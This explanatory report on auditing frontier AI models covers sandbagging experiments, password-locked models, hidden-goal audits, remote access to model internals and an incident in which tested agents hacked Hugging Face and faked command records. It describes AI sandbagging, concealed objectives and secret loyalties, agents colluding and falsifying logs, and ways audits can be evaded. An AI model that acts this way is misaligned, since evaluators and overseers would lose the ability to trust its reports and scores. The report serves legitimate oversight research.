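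Secure multi-party computation isn't practical for tests that need long answers. Llama-3.1-8B took 6.2 seconds with an input of only 16 tokens, and even a system that stored its earlier work would probably need about five seconds for each new token. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take about 40 minutes, and testing an agent that works for hours would be infeasible.

Many large closed models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. In a multi-party computation, skipping the unused weights would show both parties which weights a question activated, revealing something about the question. Hiding this would probably require computing with far more of the weights.

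Homomorphic encryption seems more likely to change this than faster multi-party protocols. For Llama-7B with 64 tokens, Ma and colleagues improved on Sigma by a factor of only 1.2. *TurboFHE* ran BERT-Base in about 1/24 of the time reported for the system whose method it used, and homomorphic encryption doesn't need a fast link between the two organisations. It would still need a computationally light proof that the developer had used the committed weights.

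Demand for benchmarks run by secure multi-party computation could grow before the method gets faster. A government that won't put its questions about cyberattacks on any company's chip might be willing to wait several hours for 500 answers.

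## Experiments on what auditors miss with query access only

In the Gemini pilot, as in most of the designs described so far, the auditor could only send prompts and read the replies. Keeping those prompts secret stops a model from scoring well by memorising the answers. It doesn't help the auditor detect a model that can do more than its replies show, or one that misbehaves only in situations the auditor never tries.

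Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. Researchers study it and other hidden flaws by planting a known flaw in a model and checking whether auditors find it.

### The argument for deeper access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, start from the point that an auditor can prove a problem exists with one harmful reply but can't prove its absence with any finite number of good ones. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, an auditor who sends 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it happen.

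An auditor who can read a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a harmful reply, instead of guessing which prompts to try. The auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that panders to its users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only collect replies that look balanced, but one with access to the activations can check whether a classifier can tell from them if the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

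Their third argument is that an auditor who can't fine-tune the model may mistake a suppressed ability for a missing one. Safety training often suppresses an ability without removing it, and further training on a small number of examples can bring it back.

They concede that queries work better on language models than on image classifiers, because people are good at writing prompts that get past a model's refusals. Attackers also developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running calculations on an open model, then reused those attacks on the closed models. An auditor without access to internals can get some of the benefit of that access in the same way.

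Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable, noting that black-box results show how the system behaves in use and that this access carries less risk for the developer. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and examines when auditors need more.

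### Abilities locked behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested the argument about fine-tuning in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, and to perform like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Since they could see each model's full ability by using the password, they could measure how much of it each method recovered.

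Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer provides very little training signal. Fine-tuning on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

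Demonstrations from a weaker model worked much less well. Performance often stayed far below the level the password revealed, however many examples the researchers added. This matters for dangerous-capability tests, because an auditor can't demonstrate a skill that no available expert or model has. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, which limits what that test can rule out.

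If an auditor has no demonstrations but can tell good answers from bad ones, it can train the model by rewarding the good ones. This recovered most of the hidden ability to write and criticise code. It worked less well on mathematics, where the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect the locks against clever prompts, so their study doesn't show that prompting fails. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), prompting and further training have easily unlocked such models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening words of the model's reply, recovers part of the hidden ability without training.

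### A game with innocent models

An auditor looking for sandbagging can miss it or wrongly flag a model that isn't sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested for both mistakes. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify which models sandbagged.

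The blue team had the models' weights throughout. In the first phase it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't train the models. In the second phase it had 80 more hours and could fine-tune them. For each model it estimated the probability of sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an innocent one.

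| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate without training | Estimate with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team was right only about Oak. It wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would give a score this bad about 19% of the time, so the score alone doesn't prove that the methods were worse than guessing.

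The team had relied mostly on prompting. It tried many instructions and looked for surprising jumps in score, expecting sandbagging models to improve more. But the scores of models that weren't sandbagging also rose, sometimes after irrelevant text. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew.

The team misjudged both models when reading their transcripts. Cedar was underperforming on purpose, but its wrong answers looked like the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as a trusted reference, padded to look larger, so the team expected more from it and read its genuine mistakes as deliberate.

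Activations gave a better signal. The blue team used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to look for signs of dishonesty. The probes gave consistently high readings on Cedar, but harmless quirks that the red team had added to other models, such as frequent double negatives, also caused high readings. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and would have done somewhat better if it had acted on them.

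Once it was allowed to train the models, the team fine-tuned all of them except Yew, which it didn't have time for. It trained each model on a single correct demonstration from a test and checked whether the model's score rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply across several tests, and the team correctly changed its mind. The team didn't have time to build this training for tasks that use software tools, so it never trained Oak on the one test where Oak sandbagged. Instead it trained Oak on other tests, saw no improvement on the hacking test, and wrongly cleared the model.

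After the game, the researchers ran the missing experiment by fine-tuning Oak on one demonstration. Its score on the hacking test rose by 35 points, which they believe would have exposed it. The password raised the score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning can also make a model seem to have hidden more ability than it did.

Models that were not sandbagging also improved when given a single demonstration. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An auditor who treats every 10-point rise as proof of sandbagging will therefore accuse honest developers.

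These false alarms matter less if the auditor only wants to know how dangerous a model could be. The auditor can then fine-tune the model and record the higher score without deciding whether the model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this approach for now, because a single demonstration from the test itself removed the sandbagging in every case. Demonstrations from other tests worked on Cedar but hardly at all on Oak.

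Training a model to stop refusing requests didn't recover its locked abilities either. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this training worked, including one from 2025 by Hofstätter and colleagues, but in their own tests it produced no gains and often reduced performance. An auditor therefore needs demonstrations of the specific task it is worried about.

The blue team did better in an easier practice game, which showed that query access can find clumsy sandbagging. Using only transcripts and prompts, the team identified one of the two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other and flagged none of the three that were not sandbagging.

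### What fine-tuning added to OpenAI's open models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the larger model before its release to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They simulated an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and used OpenAI's own training system. An outside auditor of a closed model is unlikely to get that much access.

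Fine-tuning produced large gains in biology. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three.

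In cybersecurity, fine-tuning the model on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on harder, professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Other techniques, such as letting the model choose the best of several next steps, added no more than four points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and to the web browser. Neither helped in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused and browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field.

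The comparison suggests that a private black-box audit could capture much of the gain from fine-tuning without the auditor training the model. The developer would have to supply a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests and connect it to the web. An auditor who tests only the public version could record a score of zero for a model with more knowledge than the experts.

The small gain in cybersecurity is weaker evidence that query access is enough. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively before the experiment, so there may have been little ability left to bring out. Nobody had planted a hidden skill in the model, and the researchers list ways in which they may have underestimated its potential. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release.

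### Looking for hidden goals

Sandbagging hides an ability. A model can also have a goal or bias that it doesn't disclose, and auditors have to find it without knowing what they are looking for.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective. They gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. That total doesn't separate the teams by the access they had, so it shows that people can uncover a hidden objective but not that they can do so with queries alone. The game also had no innocent models prepared to mislead the teams, unlike the one that Taylor and colleagues ran.

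Games like this are hard to repeat, because the participants know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, and tested it on 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

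The agent could always chat with the model. Some tools gave it other ways to send text:

- With prefilling, it wrote the first words of the model's reply.
- With text completion, it gave the model raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a conversation.
- With user sampling, it had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

In the "scaffolded" versions of these tools, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts and ran them all at once. Other tools let the agent read or change the model's activations.

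| Tools the agent had | Access needed | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Raw text prompts | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Raw text prompts | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Control of the reply's opening words | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Internals | 22.3% |

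The three best tools all used queries. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, made little difference on a second group, and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the other two. Averaged over the four groups, these tools did about as well as chat alone.

Access to internals did help with particular behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into interpretable features, raised that to 8, but scaffolded prefilling exposed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. No tool that used internals helped expose this, but scaffolded user sampling did so in 15 of 16 runs, because the model wrote messages from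 imaginary Anthropic staff.

These results go against the strong form of Casper and colleagues' argument, but they measure how well one agent used each tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often failed to follow up on good evidence. In one case, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, which matched the model's hidden habit of cheating on coding tests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert or a stronger agent might have understood the clue.

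Even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs, with ten guesses allowed. On the hardest group of models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five black-box techniques detected the loyalty of models trained to secretly favour a particular party 0% of the time. This held at three levels of auditor knowledge, including the third, where auditors knew what triggered the behaviour but not whom it served. Each technique used only 30 replies per model, so it could have missed occasional signs of the loyalty. But an automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also couldn't reliably tell them from models without this training.

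### Planted flaws and natural ones

Flaws that researchers plant may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident. Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that auditors can read, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, while a problem that develops over a whole training run could be more diffuse. The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Across all tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a flaw that wasn't planted.

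The same doubt applies to fine-tuning, because a password lock is a simple rule and a natural hidden ability could depend on the context in more complicated ways. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked very small models from the start of training instead of afterwards, unlocking them took two to four times as many demonstrations, though still few overall. A more capable model might also perform well during fine-tuning to avoid being changed, then underperform again elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues consider this a real possibility, but their experiment didn't test it.

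In other respects, a natural sandbagger could be easier to catch. The red team trained its models to underperform without reasoning about it, so there was no reasoning to read. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might have to work out when and how to do it, and an auditor could see this in its reasoning text. Taylor and colleagues think today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without specific training, though they say they can't give strong assurances.

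An outside auditor also has to consider that the developer might have done the training. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' true emissions from testers. The planted models are a fairly realistic test of that case, though possibly too easy, since a dishonest developer could also try to make its model resist fine-tuning.

### What an audit that only runs the model can claim

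Privacy technology can't correct a score that is too low. Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities favor the developer. If a model sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on such a test, a zero-knowledge proof would still show that the low score was computed correctly, and an enclave would sign it. Checking that customers use the same weights wouldn't help, because those weights would contain both the hidden ability and the tendency to hide it.

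If a model gives a harmful reply or solves a dangerous task during an inference-only audit, the auditor can report that with confidence. If it doesn't, the auditor can report only that the methods it tried didn't bring out the behaviour. Casper and colleagues want auditors to state their access and methods so that readers can tell how much a clean result means.

Developers could make these audits considerably stronger without exposing any weights by offering a version without refusals, letting the auditor write the opening words of replies and send raw text, and connecting the model to the tools its users have. In *AuditBench*, the best query tool beat ordinary chat by 22.5 points. Public interfaces don't always allow these options, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that most outside assessments today rely on public information and publicly accessible products.

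Scaffolded tools also suit an enclave fairly well, because they write a large batch of prompts in advance that the two parties can approve at once. But the auditor needs to read the replies and follow up on what looks odd, so an enclave that returns only a score would remove most of the benefit. AVERI received the replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Multi-party computation is still too slow for the thousands of long replies this kind of investigation needs.

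If a release decision depends on a model being unable to do something, the auditor should also fine-tune the model on good demonstrations of that task. Given the results on locked models, this might take only one example per type of task, so it would take far fewer resources than OpenAI's exercise. The developer could allow this without handing over the weights, but it would see the auditor's questions and answers unless the training took place somewhere the developer couldn't read the data. Some problems leave evidence only in the training records, so prompting and fine-tuning won't reveal them.

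## Fine-tuning and reading internals without receiving the weights

An auditor can train a closed model further, or read its internal values as it runs, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor sends instructions, and the developer's machines carry them out and return some of the results. Tlaie and Farrell call this "de facto white-box" access, because the auditor can run almost any process on the model without copying it. With this access, an auditor could test a closed model using the one-example fine-tuning that exposed planted sandbagging.

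### Training through an interface

Some developers already sell fine-tuning as a service. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4o, which customers can fine-tune through Microsoft's cloud. The auditor uploads a file of examples, each with a prompt and the reply the model should give. The developer's servers train a private copy of the model on the file, and the auditor then sends prompts to that copy.

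The auditor typically chooses the training examples, the number of passes over them and perhaps the learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. The auditor can't see which version of the model the training started from, whether it changed all the weights or only trained a small add-on, or whether the service mixed in its own safety examples.

The auditor also usually can't choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's attempts during training and so determines how the weights change. The standard formula rewards the model for reproducing the example reply word for word. An auditor who can recognise a working cyberattack but can't write one would need a formula that rewards any reply that works. Charnock and colleagues class setting a custom loss function as deeper access than uploading data.

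If the fine-tuned copy still fails the test, either the model lacks the ability or the training was too weak to bring it out. To help tell which, the auditor could add training examples about an invented country and check whether the copy has learned the name of its capital. If it has, the training worked at least for simple facts. Otherwise, the failed test is not evidence that the model lacks the ability.

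Commercial fine-tuning services normally screen uploaded examples for harmful content, which can block a legitimate test. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model could help someone fix a failed experiment with a dangerous pathogen, and uploads 300 expert answers to train it on. If the filter rejects the file, the auditor can't run the test. If it silently drops 290 of the answers, the auditor may report that 300 demonstrations didn't bring out the ability when the model saw only ten. There seems to be no published case of this, but a filter that worked properly would treat those 300 answers as misuse.

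An auditor could train on harmless examples from a neighbouring field instead. That worked on the password-locked models but hardly at all on Oak in the 2025 auditing game. The safer remedy is an account exempt from the filter, and Charnock and colleagues include "unfiltered fine-tuning" in their list of access methods.

Even then, the developer can read the uploaded file, which reveals more than a list of test questions would because it also contains the answers. The developer could use it to train the next model to refuse that kind of request.

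The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it a reason to retest a model when the developer opens a fine-tuning interface to customers. Any customer could then attempt the same training as the auditor.

### Sending an experiment to the model

NNsight is a programming library for experiments on a model's internals. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, runs those experiments on large open models. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how the two work together:

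1. The researcher downloads an outline of the model, which has the names and sizes of its layers but no weights.
2. She writes an experiment against the outline. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records which values to read, what to calculate from them, which values to overwrite and which results to return.
3. NNsight sends this record, called an intervention graph, to the host.
4. The host runs the model and carries out her steps in between the model's own.
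5. The values she marked for saving come back to her, and the rest stay on the host.

In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. The model then gives an answer with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

An auditor could use the same tools to run a dishonesty probe like those in the auditing game. In simplified form:

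```
with model.trace(prompt, remote=True):
    h = model.layers[40].output[-1]
    score = (h @ probe).save()
```

The second line reads the activations of layer 40 at the last word of the prompt. The third multiplies them by the probe's weights, adds up the results and returns a single number.

NDIF doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could support the approach while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so. Anthropic has had comparable software for years. Its researchers built an internal system called Garçon to inspect large models on a remote cluster. Garçon runs whatever code a researcher writes, whereas an intervention graph is a list of known operations. A host could check such a list automatically, much as the software in the Gemini design checks redacted code.

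NDIF would need changes before it could protect a closed model. The outline in the first step reveals the architecture. NDIF also lets users work with a copy of the model's parameters, which is harmless only because anyone can download those models. A developer would have to block requests for weights and give the layers neutral names. Even then, a researcher who received one full set of activations could count them to learn the model's width.

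The methods are less proven on strong models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on model internals and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 still used models that scored below 40% on MMLU. An auditor who used these methods on a leading closed model would often be applying them to a far more capable system than the ones their inventors used.

### What activations give away

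Suppose each layer of a model produces 4,096 activations per token, and each activation takes up 2 bytes. An auditor who reads one layer then receives about 8 kilobytes per token, or about 8 gigabytes for a million tokens. That is roughly 2,000 times as much data as the text itself, which would take up about 4 megabytes. A rival could use that data to train an imitation of the model.

Some activations reveal the weights directly. Take a small matrix inside the model:

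*W* = [[5, 2], [1, 7]]

An auditor who can overwrite the matrix's input and read its output can recover *W* one column at a time. An input of (1, 0) gives (5, 1), the first column, and an input of (0, 1) gives (2, 7), the second. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs 4,096 such inputs, and the outputs total 34 megabytes, the same size as the matrix. An auditor who can only read activations could collect the inputs and outputs from ordinary text and solve for the weights, although rounding would make the result approximate.

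The 8 gigabytes from a million tokens could hold 244 matrices of this size, or about 4 billion weights. But the size of a download is a poor measure of how many weights it exposes, because 34 well-chosen megabytes reveal a whole matrix, while a gigabyte from one point in the network may reveal no weights exactly.

### Limits on what comes back

The best protection is to do the analysis on the host and return only a summary. If an auditor runs the probe on 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, the model processes a million tokens, but the host returns only 10,000 scores. At 2 bytes each, the scores take up 20 kilobytes, compared with 8 gigabytes for the activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues do the analysis on the host for speed. They contrast NDIF with Petals, a service that runs models across volunteers' computers, where a researcher who wants to change activations has to download them,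 edit them and send them back.

Scores can also leak weights, since a dishonest auditor could return one weight in place of each score. At 10,000 scores per experiment, copying one matrix would take nearly 1,700 experiments, so capping the number of experiments would prevent this.

Tlaie and Farrell also propose limiting bandwidth. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying a model with 30 billion 2-byte weights would take about a week, which is as long as some outside testers get. A cap of 1 kilobyte a second would limit the auditor to about 600 megabytes a week, or one layer's activations for some 74,000 tokens. That would keep the auditor from stealing a whole model, but they could still copy 18 of the matrices above, so the host has to check what each experiment returns.

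NNsight can work out the size of every value before an experiment runs, and researchers use this feature to catch mistakes. A host could also use it to automatically approve any experiment that returns only a few numbers from permitted layers, and send the rest to a human reviewer.

These limits make the auditor's work harder. An auditor who receives only scores can't see why a probe gave a high reading. In the auditing game, harmless quirks also set off the probes, and someone who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken them for dishonesty. Research on internals also takes a lot of exploration before anyone knows what to measure. If a person must approve each step, the auditor will probably try fewer ideas.

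The developer could reduce this burden by giving the auditor a workspace on its own servers, where the auditor can study the activations freely but export only small results. But the developer could watch the workspace and learn which layers the auditor examined and what it suspected. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having an AI model summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. The auditor would then have to trust whoever chose and instructed that model.

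### Models without safeguards

Developers can also give an auditor a version of the model without its safeguards. A "helpful-only" model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The developer can also switch off the separate filters that screen prompts and replies. The auditor needs only an ordinary query interface, so the weights are no more exposed than usual.

The auditor still has to trust that the version has no safeguards and that removing them didn't make the model less capable. The auditor can roughly check the first by sending requests that the public model refuses, and the second by comparing the two versions on harmless questions. Neither check would expose a skill that the developer had deliberately suppressed.

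The developer can also run the auditor's experiment itself. The auditor sends the training examples, the settings and the test, and the developer reports the result. This needs no new interface and allows training methods that the developer would never offer outsiders. But the result depends on how hard the developer tried, and a half-hearted training run produces a reassuringly low score. The auditor can ask for the full logs and include the same control as before. It could also ask the developer to run the procedure on an open model, so that the auditor can repeat that run and compare the results.

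An auditor may receive much less than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was more useful than no statement, but METR couldn't check it.

### Who has had deeper access

The access publicly documented in 2025 and 2026 was mostly to models with fewer safeguards, and it often involved governments. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between the US government's AI testing centre and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models, and developers "frequently provide" it with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which could prevent the developer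 from seeing the government's questions. The announcement mentions neither fine-tuning nor activations.

Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, non-public configurations and data about its safety classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The same article reports that Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its defences, so losing that access could affect safety as well as oversight. Even when Anthropic did grant access, outside testers had little time. Charnock and colleagues report that they had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and about the same with Sonnet 4.5.

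The terms for private evaluators vary by developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), which draws on a survey of companies, reports that the deepest access xAI had given outsiders was to a helpful-only or base model without filters. xAI didn't name the evaluators. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, but its own experts rated the severity of the harm in the model's outputs and wrote the reports. A developer that rates the results has a lot of influence over an audit's conclusion, whatever the level of access.

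None of these accounts describes an outsider who fine-tuned a closed frontier model or ran experiments on its activations. Such work may have gone unreported, since *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies arrange this kind of access through individual contracts whose terms rarely become public.

### Security rules for deeper access

Tlaie and Farrell would prefer auditors to do this work at the developer's site, but think governments would resist foreign inspectors without an international body like the one for nuclear energy. For remote audits, they sort the threats by the attacker's skill and by how deliberate the act is. The threats range from an evaluator accidentally posting a password online to a government breaking into the evaluator's systems to steal the weights. They recommend limits on bandwidth, isolated networks, accounts restricted to each person's role, and logs that nobody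 can alter.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate the risks of each kind of access. Google supported the report, which comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. It draws on 39 experts, and its ratings are only indicative.

| Risk | Querying | Reading internals | Changing internals, including fine-tuning |
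|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Tampering with the model | – | – | High |
| Getting past the safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use for real-world harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Access that outlasts the audit | Medium | – | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model is the riskiest kind of access. That seems too strong for a fine-tuning interface, because an auditor who tampers with a private copy does no harm to the developer's customers, who use a different one. Their high rating for real-world harm is more convincing, since a fine-tuned copy can be more dangerous than anything the developer sells.

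The proposed controls include sandboxed fine-tuning, passwords that expire automatically, reviews of logged sessions, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data afterwards. These protect developers well, but a developer that reviews the auditor's sessions also sees the auditor's method. An independent reviewer could hold the logs instead and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

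### Training inside an enclave

An enclave could hide the auditor's training examples from the developer, but the published pilots don't show that fine-tuning this way works, because the 2024 test by Trask and colleagues and the Gemini pilot only ran models on prompts. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that nobody knew whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. The Gemini pilot probably answered that question for one fairly small model, but training a model takes more memory than running it on prompts.

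A common training method stores each weight along with a correction and two running averages of past corrections, so a model with 30 billion 2-byte weights would need about 240 gigabytes instead of 60, all the memory of three H100s. The auditor could instead train a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a typical adapter has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. Fine-tuning the 30-billion-weight model this way on a single GPU therefore looks feasible, though tight.

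The software is probably a bigger obstacle. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI had to trust some of Google's own functions without reading them, and training would add more such functions. Work on internals might be easier to support, since Trask and colleagues had already proposed adding NNsight so that a researcher could work without seeing a model's architecture. The returned values would need the same limits as before, because an enclave doesn't protect what the approved code sends out.

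The developer also could not see the training data, so it could not use a filter to detect someone training the model to plan a real attack. As in any double-blind test, allowing only a fixed batch of prompts and short replies would help.

### Who keeps the dangerous copy

A successful elicitation test can create a model that is better at causing harm than any on sale. The controls that Hurel and colleagues list do not cover who should hold that model afterwards.

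The auditor is a poor choice to hold the fine-tuned copy, because the weights could leak. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Leaving the copy with the developer adds less risk, since the developer already has the original weights and could repeat the training. But a finished copy would still be useful to an intruder or a dishonest employee, who would otherwise need the examples and the skill to train one.

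Deleting the fine-tuned copy after the test seems the best default. If someone later disputes the result, the developer and auditor can recreate the copy from the training examples and settings, as long as the developer has kept the original weights. An adapter is especially easy to delete because it is separate from those weights. Running the test in an enclave would make deletion more credible, since an enclave clears its memory when it shuts down, whereas an auditor using an ordinary interface has to trust the developer to delete the copy.

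The auditor should keep the training examples encrypted and share them with as few people as possible. Charnock and colleagues warn that such datasets could help attackers if they leaked, and someone could use them to fine-tune an open model. If the fine-tuning ran in an enclave, the developer would hold the weights and the auditor would hold the examples, so neither could rebuild the dangerous model alone. An ordinary fine-tuning interface would give the developer both.

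## Evaluators working inside AI companies

A developer can also show its secrets to trusted outsiders and rely on a contract to stop them from sharing them. Evaluators in the developer's offices can read its logs, question its staff and change their plans when something looks odd, which is hard to do with an enclave that runs one approved program. But the developer chooses the evaluators, agrees on the scope with them and usually has some say over what they publish.

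### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier worked on the password-locked models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation.

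The evaluators spent six days at OpenAI. The visit was planned for two, but the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They interviewed nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and private reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

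The extra visits mattered because the investigators at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit they received 1,196, covering nearly all the agents that had used the main message board. They also learned that a word they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. Other auditors could use this check wherever two records overlap, because a company that removed a transcript would also have to remove the matching messages to hide the gap.

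OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR saw no sign that it had. A daily cryptographic commitment to the logs would give better evidence, because an auditor could later confirm that nobody had changed them after that day. It wouldn't expose records that were false when they were written, and over 7% of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent had faked the record of a command.

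Reading all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person about 33 working years, assuming a million tokens each, and many were longer than that. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, but one left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR can't rule out that the model misled them. An open model on OpenAI's servers could have reread a sample of the transcripts without sending them to a rival company. OpenAI also gave METR about $400,000 of free computing, but METR took no payment.

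### What the agreement left out

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR had wanted a wider scope. According to The Decoder, it had proposed that investigators try to trace misbehaviour to specific training runs and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Without the training records, outsiders can describe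 what the agents did but can't say much about whether the next model will do the same.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. This helps readers, but they can't check it themselves.

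METR admits that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected its judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors are so frank about depending on a host's goodwill, but the pressure exists even when they don't mention it.
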